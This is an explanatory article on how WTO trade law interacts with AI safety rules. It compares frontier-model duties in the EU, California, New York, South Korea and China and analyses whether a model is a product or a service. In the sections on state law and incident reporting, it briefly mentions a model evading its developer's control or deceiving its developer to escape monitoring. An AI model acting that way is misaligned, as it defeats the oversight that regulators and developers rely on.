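# Will trade law spread AI safety standards across countries or split them?

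## What do AI safety standards have to do with trade law?

AI safety standards, in the everyday sense, are the rules, technical documents and tests that governments and standards bodies use to keep AI systems from causing harm. Trade law is the set of treaties in which governments promise to limit the burdens they place on foreign goods and services. Both apply whenever a company sells AI in another country that has its own AI safety requirements.

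Suppose a developer in Canada sells one model in Europe, the United States and China. The EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring for the model's high-risk uses. An employer in New York City may not use it to help decide whom to hire unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. In China, the developer faces national technical standards that *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes as mandatory. The same model therefore needs different tests and paperwork in each place. More rules may apply if it is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

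Each of these governments can defend its rules as protection for its own public. But each rule also burdens foreign suppliers, and a government could shelter a local competitor by writing a "safety" rule that only foreigners find hard to meet. Much of trade law is meant to separate genuine protections from disguised barriers without taking away a country's right to regulate. AI is already part of that effort. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023) reports that in 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee that deals with product rules.

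### Rules, standards and checks

Trade lawyers use "standard" more narrowly than most people who write about AI. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, distinguishes documents by whether compliance is mandatory. A technical regulation is mandatory and sets out a product's characteristics or the related processes and methods used to make it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are an example, if an AI system counts as a product.

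A standard, in the treaty's sense, is a document from a recognised body that firms don't have to follow. ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is voluntary, and Faveri and colleagues think it is about as close to wide adoption as anything could be this early. Conformity assessment, such as New York City's bias audit, is testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement.

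A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. A Chinese national standard that developers must follow is a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. In Europe, a voluntary standard can have much of the force of law. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards that match the AI Act's requirements. Developers may ignore these standards, but the law presumes that a system that meets them also meets the Act. Following them therefore becomes the easiest way to comply, and much of what matters to engineers ends up in the standards rather than the Act.

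### The treaties and whom they bind

The WTO's agreements bind its 166 members as governments. Only governments can bring complaints, and the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, tells exporters that they must work through their own. A complaining government may not have to show that it lost money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), the research arm of the US Congress, though the WTO's appeal judges suggested this without quite deciding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* sets out the steps of a case. The governments first hold consultations. If these fail, the complainant can have a panel examine the measure and report, and either side can appeal. A government that loses is supposed to change the measure by a deadline. The WTO does not repeal the law itself, but if the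 government misses the deadline, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs.

The appeal stage of WTO disputes no longer works. The United States blocks new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, on the ground that it had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the ruling unresolved by appealing to a court that has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on some of its tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). Some members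 have agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals, but only for disputes among themselves. A repair does not look close. *TIMELINE* (Trade β Blog, 2026), which follows the reform talks, finds that members have failed to narrow their differences, and a day of discussion at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé produced nothing meaningful. A WTO ruling against an AI safety rule could still embarrass the government that lost, but it might never become enforceable.

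The TBT Agreement binds every WTO member and covers products. It mainly requires that technical regulations treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. The EU's rules fall under the provisions for central governments. The agreement makes national governments "fully responsible" for state and city rules, although they need only take the reasonable measures available to them to bring those rules into line. Several American states have passed their own AI laws. If another country objected to California's rules, the US federal government would have to answer the complaint through the same dispute procedure as for a federal rule.

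Services come under a separate treaty, the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995), or GATS. It also binds every member, and it covers measures by central, regional and local governments and by private bodies using powers a government has delegated to them. A developer that sells access to a model from servers at home is supplying a service across a border, while one that sells through a subsidiary in Paris is using what the treaty calls commercial presence. Members must generally treat suppliers from all other members alike. Whether they must also open the market, or treat foreign suppliers no worse than their own, depends on a schedule of promises that each government negotiated sector by sector, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. The WTO Secretariat counted commitments on computer services in 84 of 141 schedules in *Trading with Intelligence*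 (2025). Complaints follow the same route from consultations to possible retaliation, so the practical difference is how much each government has promised.

Neither agreement binds companies, and the Canadian developer generally cannot cite the TBT Agreement to a European regulator as a reason to skip a test. It has to comply with the AI Act or leave the EU market. Meanwhile, it can try to persuade the Canadian government to take up its case, but the government may have other priorities in its dealings with the EU that year.

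### How rules come together, and how they stay apart

Two countries that worry about a frontier model helping someone make a biological weapon might both require tests before release. They could harmonise by adopting the same requirement, perhaps even the same test and cut-off score. Or they could keep separate requirements and practise mutual recognition, in which each accepts test results or certificates from the other. In a stronger form of mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's rules, so a model that is lawful in one may be sold in both.

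Equivalence is a judgement that a different foreign rule achieves the same goal. Suppose one country requires outside testers and its neighbour lets developers run their own tests under supervision. The stricter country could study its neighbour's system, decide that it catches the same dangers, and admit those models, whether or not the neighbour does the same in return. The TBT Agreement obliges members only to give "positive consideration" to equivalence. Its wording is firmer on test results, since members must accept foreign results "whenever possible". In both cases, though, the importing government must first be satisfied that the foreign system is good enough, which gives a reluctant government a lot of room to refuse.

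Companies' safety practices can converge across countries even if governments don't agree on standards. A company may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest rule it faces and sell it everywhere. When the strictest rule is European, scholars call this the Brussels effect.

Rules also stay different across countries for several reasons. Some governments want different things. The WTO Secretariat expects rules about public morals, dignity and fairness to fragment because societies weigh those values differently. Other governments want roughly the same thing, but their rules diverge because they draft them separately, without agreed definitions of the main terms. Faveri and colleagues report that geopolitical strain has reduced cooperation between the European standards bodies and their international counterparts, and they warn that American tariffs and export controls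 may push China further towards its own AI ecosystem. Firms can also help keep rules apart by building a separate version of a product for each market or by avoiding markets with awkward rules.

Differences between countries' rules do not always block trade. Faveri and colleagues compare AI to container shipping, where countries drive on different sides of the road and set different speed limits, but goods still move between them because everyone accepts the same container. They acknowledge that AI is more complicated than this. Shippers could agree on the size of a container without agreeing on what it may carry, but for frontier models, safety regulators worry about the contents. Common documentation formats would save developers some work but would not settle which models are too dangerous to sell.

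It is also unclear how much a split would cost. The OECD and the WTO have estimated that dividing the world's data-flow rules along geopolitical lines would cost more than 1 per cent of real GDP, but that estimate is of little use for judging the cost of divided safety tests. Faveri and colleagues point out that fragmentation favours large firms, which can afford to build different systems for different legal environments. This is a serious concern for AI in general, but probably less so for frontier rules, which apply mostly to wealthy developers.

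### Three levels of convergence

"Are the rules converging?" has no single answer, because rules can converge on three levels:

- **Legal duties:** what the law obliges a developer to do, such as assessing a model for serious risks before release.
- **Technical standards:** the documents that spell out how to do it.
- **Tests and evidence:** what a regulator will accept as proof that the developer has done it.

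Countries can adopt the same legal duties but different technical standards. If Canada copied the AI Act word for word but pointed developers to ISO/IEC standards, while Europe relied on its own, a Canadian developer would face the same legal duty in both places but two sets of engineering instructions. Countries with different laws could also cooperate on testing. In 2024 a number of government AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models, formed an international network. One of its aims is for countries to recognise each other's national risk assessments, although the institutes differ in their legal powers. If that worked, a developer could run an evaluation once and give the results to several governments whose laws have little in common. This might save a company more on testing than a treaty on legal duties would.

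Shared principles are weaker evidence than any of these, because declarations of principle don't specify which tests a developer should run. The WTO Secretariat found that international AI initiatives align on core principles but that there is no global agreement on terminology. The closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had 62 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, and contained no specific follow-up mechanism.

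### Convergence is not safety

Countries' rules can become more alike (convergence) without demanding more of developers (stringency). If every country repealed its testing requirements, their rules on testing would fully converge, but nobody would be safer. Faveri and colleagues describe a shift of emphasis around the Paris summit, from safety towards innovation and adoption. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI that January, the EU scaled back its plans for an AI liability law, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The renaming did not itself weaken any rule, and the three governments acted for their own reasons, but they were moving in broadly the same direction, which was not towards stricter law.

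The TBT Agreement's preamble leaves each country free to protect its people at the level it considers appropriate. Its main articles limit how far a country's rules may burden trade, but the agreement does not require any country to have safety rules. A trading partner may therefore bring a complaint against a government that tests frontier models too heavily, but it has no claim under the treaty against one that never tests them. On its own, the treaty seems more likely to weaken unusually strict rules than to strengthen lax ones. International standards can have the opposite effect, because a country with few AI experts can adopt a demanding standard that others have written.

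There is also a case for letting rules differ. Faveri and colleagues argue that many overlapping centres of authority may suit AI better than a single one, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage water and fisheries. The argument is strongest where little is known. If nobody is sure which tests reveal a dangerous capability, several countries trying different tests may learn faster than a bloc whose members have all adopted the wrong one. But a dangerous model released in the most lenient country may spread to others.

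Trade law could also constrain frontier AI rules without making them more or less alike across countries. A government might narrow or abandon a rule because it fears a WTO case. But because the WTO's Appellate Body currently cannot hear appeals, an objection from a large trading partner or a threat of tariffs may worry the government more.

Trade law could entrench AI safety standards. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a technical regulation is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves a listed objective, such as safety, and follows the relevant international standard. A country that challenges the regulation can try to rebut the presumption, but the burden is on it to do so. If methods for testing frontier AI models become an international standard, national rules that follow them will be harder to challenge, and firms that have paid to comply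 will have less reason to oppose those rules. The presumption would also protect rules based on a standard that is weak or that newer models have made obsolete. A government that wanted a tougher test would lose the presumption and would have to justify its choice if another WTO member asked.

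## How far do the rules for frontier models already differ?

The EU, California, New York and South Korea have each enacted duties for developers of the most capable models without waiting for an international standard on testing them. China covers some of the same products through its rules on generative AI services. Outside China, the laws require developers to assess severe risks, take steps against them, and tell a public authority something about both. They differ on which models they cover, how much the authority sees, and whether it can object to a release.

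### Which models count

The EU AI Act's legal version of a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold because of their capabilities or number of users.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same number. The developer of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would normally have all of the EU's duties and none from either state.

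In the two states, a developer's duties also depend on revenue. Developers whose corporate groups took in more than $500 million in the previous year have the full set of duties. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU has no revenue test, so a lab that has spent heavily on computing but sold almost nothing has the full set of EU duties.

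South Korea's AI Basic Act also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but a government decree adds further criteria, including how severely the system could affect people's lives and rights. China's binding rules have no compute threshold and apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover quite modest chatbots but not a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

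Moving abroad doesn't exempt a developer from these laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that the EU's rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. "Code" marks an entry from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice rather than the AI Act.

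| | EU | California | New York | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Basic Act | Interim measures on generative AI; labelling measures |
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations, or Commission designation | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, plus other criteria | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million for full duties | Over $500 million for full duties | None for safety duties | None |
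| Developer publishes | Summary of training content; Code: summaries of safety documents where needed | Risk framework; report on each new model | Risk framework; report on each new model | Notices and labels for generative AI | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Developer files | Notice of crossing the threshold, within two weeks; Code: full framework and model report | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same summaries, plus an ownership and contact statement | Results of its risk assessment and mitigation | Algorithm filing and security assessment, if the service can sway public opinion |
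| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No fixed deadline in the Act | No frontier-specific deadline |
| Outside evaluation | Code: yes, with exceptions | No duty, but the developer reports how far it used outsiders | Same as California | No duty | Provider may assess itself or hire an assessor |
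| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Depends on other laws; regulators can suspend a service |
| Start | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 | 15 August 2023; labelling from 1 September 2025 |

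### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

California and New York mostly leave it to developers to set the danger threshold and decide which safeguards are good enough. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so cautious lawyers might advise developers to promise less.

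New York's RAISE Act takes most of its wording from California's law. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to another firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a mass-casualty weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

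The remaining differences are fairly small. New York requires faster incident reports and charges large developers for the cost of supervision. California protects whistleblowers, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from its final text. The two states' rules could still diverge, because New York's new AI office may consider more reporting requirements without another vote of the legislature.

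EU law goes further than the two American state laws. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft. The Commission can require further measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model or order its recall. Neither state law contains a comparable power.

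The article is short, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and, if the model fails, holds it back or adds safeguards. It normally brings in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed or it cannot find qualified ones. It then sends a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

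A developer may decline to follow the Code, but it must then show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, whereas meeting the harmonised European standards that may eventually replace it would.

South Korea's law has similar requirements to the EU's but weaker enforcement. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The penalties are much smaller than the EU's, and a developer that breaches these safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys a corrective order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

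China's frontier-risk provisions are mainly voluntary. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it creates no duties of its own. The binding rules mostly cover services and what they produce. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes this as regulation by scenario, with separate instruments for problems such as deepfakes and generated content. It finds that the EU, the United States and China are all moving towards transparency and risk-based rules. That is true at a high level, but a regulator can learn little from an algorithm filing in Beijing about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

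### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act, but not its rules for frontier models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are defined by what they are used for rather than how powerful they are. The duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. According to the preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

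New York City's bias audit already applies when employers use the Canadian developer's model to choose staff, but the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. A hiring tool on the European market before December 2027 will be exempt from those duties until its design changes significantly. A tool intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design does not change.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

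The Omnibus did change how the EU supervises frontier developers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also gains sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For those systems it can inspect premises in the EU, demand access and impose daily penalties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists this as strengthened supervision. The change probably matters more to a frontier developer than the delays do.

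Some smaller changes apply to generative systems. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until that same December date to start marking their output as AI-generated.

### Will federal law replace the state laws?

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, several of which would pre-empt (override) state laws (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would pre-empt state laws for three years, and a safety group criticised it as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year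 preemption of state laws*, 2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had considered a stronger proposal. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of these proposals appears to have become law since.

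President Trump has tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress, through Executive Order 14365. According to the University of Turku's analysis, it is uncertain whether the order would survive a constitutional challenge. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with California's SB 53 and prepare for New York's law, which takes effect in January.

If Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, developers would have less paperwork, but the gap between American and European rules would grow. The Senate draft would bring American law closer to the EU's in one important way, since both governments could stop a release, though they might still disagree about a particular model.

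Both state laws already allow a limited form of equivalence. If a federal rule on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's, the state can let developers follow that rule instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report. The option covers only federal rules, so even a thorough report to the AI Office in Brussels would not count.

### One model in four markets

Suppose the Canadian developer releases a new model on 1 March 2027. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, and the company earned $2 billion in 2026. It sells access to the model in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, and it has signed the Code. Assume, too, that the model meets South Korea's extra criteria. The developer then has the following duties:

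1. **Notice to the Commission.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. No other authority accepts this notice as a substitute for its own filings.
2. **Risk framework.** One core document can serve all four places. California and New York require publication and a yearly review, while the AI Office receives the full version.
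3. **Testing and mitigation.** One testing programme can supply evidence everywhere. The Code's demand for outside evaluators sets the standard, and the same safeguards can reduce the risks that South Korea and the EU require the developer to address.
4. **Release report.** California and New York accept the same report, including as part of a "system card", the document that many developers already publish with a model. The EU's report needs more detail, so the developer will probably write a longer confidential version.
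5. **Internal-use summaries.** The same summary can go to both states every three months.
6. **Security.** One security programme can meet the EU's duty to protect the model and supply the description that the two states require.
7. **Incident reports.** One reporting system can work for everyone if it follows the shortest deadline, though each authority may have its own form.
8. **General EU documentation.** The developer needs technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Parts of the release report can be reused, but most of this is separate work.
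9. **Registration and representatives.** New York requires a statement of ownership and contacts every two years, plus a share of the office's costs. The EU and South Korea require local representatives. These are separate tasks.
10. **Whistleblower channels.** California requires an anonymous internal channel for staff who manage critical safety risks. This is separate too, although the company could offer the channel to all its employees.
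11. **Labels on generated content.** The EU and South Korea both require forms of disclosure or marking. One technical system may satisfy both, with local changes to what users see.

None of the eleven duties forces the developer to break one law to obey another. For seven of them, the developer can use most of the same work in at least two places. The other four are mostly additional filings or procedures. If the developer's revenue were $400 million instead, it would no longer need a published framework or quarterly summaries in the two states, but its EU duties would stay the same.

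A shared form would not remove every difference between the incident rules, because they cover different events. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code gives the developer five days to report a serious security breach. In California and New York, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside any test for that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. In Europe it may have nothing to report until harm follows. The developer can handle this by reporting widely and early, but the three authorities will not necessarily learn about the same events.

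Combining documents also carries a legal risk. If a developer copies its European commitments into the framework it publishes in California and then breaks them, the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Some companies may therefore keep two documents even where one would be enough.

### Where the rules really conflict

Rules conflict directly only when one government forbids what another demands. The most likely cause is secrecy. The AI Office might want detailed results from testing a model for biological weapons risks, which the developer's own government has classified. The state laws let developers redact published documents for national security, but a European regulator deciding whether to allow a release might need the redacted details.

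If the developer offered its model to the public in China, it would probably have to file its algorithm, pass a security assessment and label its output. It could reuse some technical evidence. But Chinese rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Extra documentation would not meet those requirements, so the developer would have to change how the model answers, most likely through a separate Chinese version.

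Among the other four places, the rules differ mostly in duplicated or additional paperwork. The filings should be a minor expense for a company with $2 billion in revenue. The EU's substantive duties could cost much more, because outside testing may delay a release and the Commission may demand stronger safeguards. If the Commission restricted the model, the developer could still sell it in California while European customers waited.

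## Is an AI model a product or a service under WTO law?

If the European Commission restricted the Canadian developer's model, Canada could complain to the WTO, but it would first have to choose a treaty. The TBT Agreement covers goods, and GATS covers services. Neither mentions AI, and no panel appears to have decided which treaty a model falls under. Which one applies probably depends on how the model reaches the customer and on what the disputed rule requires the developer to do.

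### Why the choice of treaty matters

The TBT Agreement gives a complaining government more grounds to challenge a rule. Its ban on unnecessary trade restrictions binds every member for all products, even when a rule treats domestic and foreign products alike. A rule on goods that isn't a technical regulation still has to satisfy the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. *WTO Seal Products Case*, a legal commentary, calls the TBT Agreement generally stricter than the GATT because it adds direct necessity requirements and has no general list of exceptions.

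Under GATS, much more depends on each government's schedule of promises. Where a government has promised market access, it may not impose certain limits, most of them on quantity, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the United States had completely banned a service it had promised to admit, and the WTO's Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero. The other main promise, national treatment, is not to favour domestic suppliers. GATS has only a weak version of the TBT Agreement's necessity test, which applies only in sectors where the government has made promises.

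Suppose the EU requires every developer to run an expensive safety test before releasing a model. Canada could argue under the TBT Agreement that a cheaper test would protect Europeans just as well. Its case under GATS would be weaker, because the test is not a quota and European developers must run it too. GATS might serve Canada better if the EU banned the model outright, provided the EU had promised market access for that service. Either complaint could fail, but a government challenging an even-handed testing rule has good reason to call the model a product.

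### Three ways to sell the same model

If the developer puts its model inside a surgical robot, the robot is a product, and a rule about the software that guides its arm is a rule about the robot, just as a rule about brakes is a rule about a car. Governments already take this view of similar machines. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021) reports that governments have notified a growing number of draft rules on drones, autonomous vehicles and internet-connected devices under the TBT Agreement.

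Classification is harder if the robot sends images to a server in Toronto and waits for instructions, because the hospital has then bought both a machine and a continuing service. But in *EC–Bananas III* (1997), the Appellate Body accepted that a single measure can fall under both the goods and the services treaties if it concerns a service supplied together with a good.

Downloadable weights are the hardest case, and a lawyer could defend either classification. The customer keeps the file and can run it for years without further contact with the developer, as with a good. If the developer mailed the same file on a disk, the disk would be a good, and it seems odd for the law to change because the customer downloaded the file instead. The TBT Agreement covers "all products" and does not expressly require a product to be a physical object. However, downloads do not pass through customs, and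 WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether digital content is a good.

Customers who use a model over the internet send a question to the developer's computers and get a reply, but never receive the model itself. This looks like a service supplied across a border, and the treaty's age is a weak objection to treating it as one. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include distribution over the internet, whether or not that had been feasible when China joined the WTO. By the same reasoning, a commitment from the 1990s to open the market for data processing could cover a language model.

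It is less clear which promise applies. Many governments wrote their schedules using a 1991 United Nations classification, which has separate entries for data processing, database services and medical services. Each service is supposed to fall under only one entry. General access to a model is probably data processing. A diagnostic app built on the model is more likely to be a medical service, since the panel in *China–Electronic Payment Services* (2012) classified an integrated service by the entry that described the whole of it. A government that has opened data processing but not health care has therefore probably not promised to admit such an app. An ordinary chatbot is harder to classify, because one subscriber may use it for translation, help with a contract and medical advice.

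The EU's AI Act largely avoids the question of whether a model is a product or a service. Its preamble says that a developer can place a general-purpose model on the market through an online interface, a download or a physical copy, and the same duties apply in each case. But the Act's wording doesn't determine how the model is classified under a WTO treaty.

### The test for a technical regulation

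Even if a model is a product, the TBT Agreement's rules on technical regulations apply only to measures that meet its definition. *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement* traces the usual test to *EC–Asbestos* (2001), a dispute over a French ban. The measure must:

1. apply to an identifiable product or group of products;
2. lay down one or more characteristics of the product;
3. make compliance mandatory.

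In the French case, the ban on raw asbestos fibres did not by itself lay down any product characteristic, because it did not specify what the fibres should be like. The ban on products containing asbestos did so in negative form, by requiring products such as brake linings and cement to be free of it. A government need not name the products a rule covers, as long as people can tell which ones it means.

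A rule can count as "mandatory" even if products can be sold without meeting it. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the United States let shops sell tuna without a "dolphin-safe" label, but anyone who made a claim about dolphin safety had to meet the legal definition. The Appellate Body held that this made the labelling scheme a technical regulation.

### The AI Act's high-risk rules

This example assumes that a hiring tool a European employer installs on its own computers counts as a product. The Act defines AI systems for recruitment by their intended purpose, so they are an identifiable group. Compliance will be mandatory once the delayed duties begin.

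The middle part of the test is harder to apply. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, sets out the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and several describe the system itself. It must record events automatically, allow human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An engineer could check for all of these by examining the finished system. The system also needs a CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, and the definition of a technical regulation expressly includes marking requirements.

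Other requirements concern the provider's work. The provider must manage risks, govern its training data, and run a quality management system with procedures for design, testing and monitoring. Some of these requirements also affect the product. For example, a hiring tool trained on bad records will make bad recommendations, so a rule on data governance is indirectly a rule about accuracy.

On balance, the high-risk rules look like a technical regulation, at least for tools that count as products. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2025) reports in *From Transparency to Standards* that the trade lawyer Marta Soprana reaches this conclusion about the Act. In Soprana's view, the Act applies to products that use AI, lays down characteristics according to their risk, and is mandatory. Da Fonseca Azevedo is more cautious and asks whether a risk-based scheme is really about the product's characteristics. The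 doubt is fair, but it may confuse the risk level, which determines which systems the rules cover, with the requirements for logging, oversight and accuracy, which set out what those systems must be like.

### Rules about how a product is made

Rules for frontier AI raise a harder problem because many of them govern how a developer trains, secures and manages a model. If one developer kept its model's weights under tight security and another left them on a poorly protected server, the two models could still behave identically, and no test of the finished models would reveal the difference.

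Trade lawyers have argued for decades about rules on how products are made, mostly in connection with food and the environment. Some production methods change the product, as pasteurising changes milk, while others leave no trace in it, such as catching fish without harming dolphins. According to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the older GATT Standards Code, which only some countries joined, covered product specifications but excluded production processes. The TBT Agreement extends to some processes, because it covers documents that lay down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The word "their" refers to the characteristics, so a process counts only if it is related to them, but the treaty does not specify how closely.

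The Appellate Body had a chance to explain this in *EC–Seal Products*. The EU had banned seal products, with exceptions for products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, for some by-products of hunts that manage marine resources, and for goods that travellers brought in. Canada and Norway complained. The panel found that the ban laid down a product characteristic because it required products not to contain seal, much as France had required products not to contain asbestos.

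The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in *European Communities* (2014). It looked for the main feature of the measure as a whole and decided that the EU was not really regulating what products contained. The EU could admit one pair of sealskin gloves and refuse an identical pair, depending on who had killed the seals and why. The hunter's identity and the purpose of the hunt are not product characteristics. The certificates that importers needed did not change the result, since they only showed which products came under the exceptions.

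The remaining question was whether the EU had laid down a related process. The WTO Appellate Body said that a related process must have a "sufficient nexus" to the product's characteristics, but did not say how close that connection must be. Norway had proposed that a process is related if following it determines whether the product can have a particular characteristic, and the judges neither adopted nor rejected this test. They thought the text of the EU's rules gave them some basis for a decision, but the panel had not explored the point and the complainants had barely developed it on appeal. The WTO's short summary of the case, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), records that the judges did not rule on whether the EU had laid down related processes, and that the panel's other conclusions under the TBT Agreement lost their legal effect. The EU still lost under GATT because it could not justify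 the way its exceptions worked.

### What the palm oil cases added

Ten years later a panel read "characteristics" more broadly. The EU had set targets for renewable energy in transport and limited how much fuel made from food and feed crops could count towards them. It planned to gradually stop counting fuel from crops with a high risk of "indirect land-use change", which happens when fuel crops take over fields used for food and farmers clear forests or wetlands to replace them. Only palm oil met the EU's criteria for high risk, and Malaysia brought a WTO complaint.

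In *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), the WTO panel agreed with the EU that the effects of growing a crop are not in themselves a feature of the fuel made from it. But it reasoned that the EU had used those effects to single out a crop, and that being made from a particular crop is a feature of the fuel. A product's raw materials therefore count among its characteristics, even if the government singled them out because of effects on distant forests. The panel considered this consistent with *EC–Sardines* (2002), in which the EU had reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species of fish.

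The EU objected that this would drastically widen the definition. It argued that governments' tariff schedules, which distinguish hundreds of products by their raw materials, would all become technical regulations. The WTO panel answered that a tariff applies only to imports and does not prescribe what a product must be like. Companies could still lawfully sell palm oil fuel in Europe, but the panel found compliance mandatory because there was little or no demand for fuel that didn't count towards the targets.

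Malaysia had argued, as a fallback, that the EU had laid down a related process. The panel saw no need to decide that, so the question from the seal case stayed open. Da Fonseca Azevedo reads the ruling as making being "renewable" a product characteristic. That seems to go further than the panel, which identified a much more concrete characteristic, origin in a specific crop.

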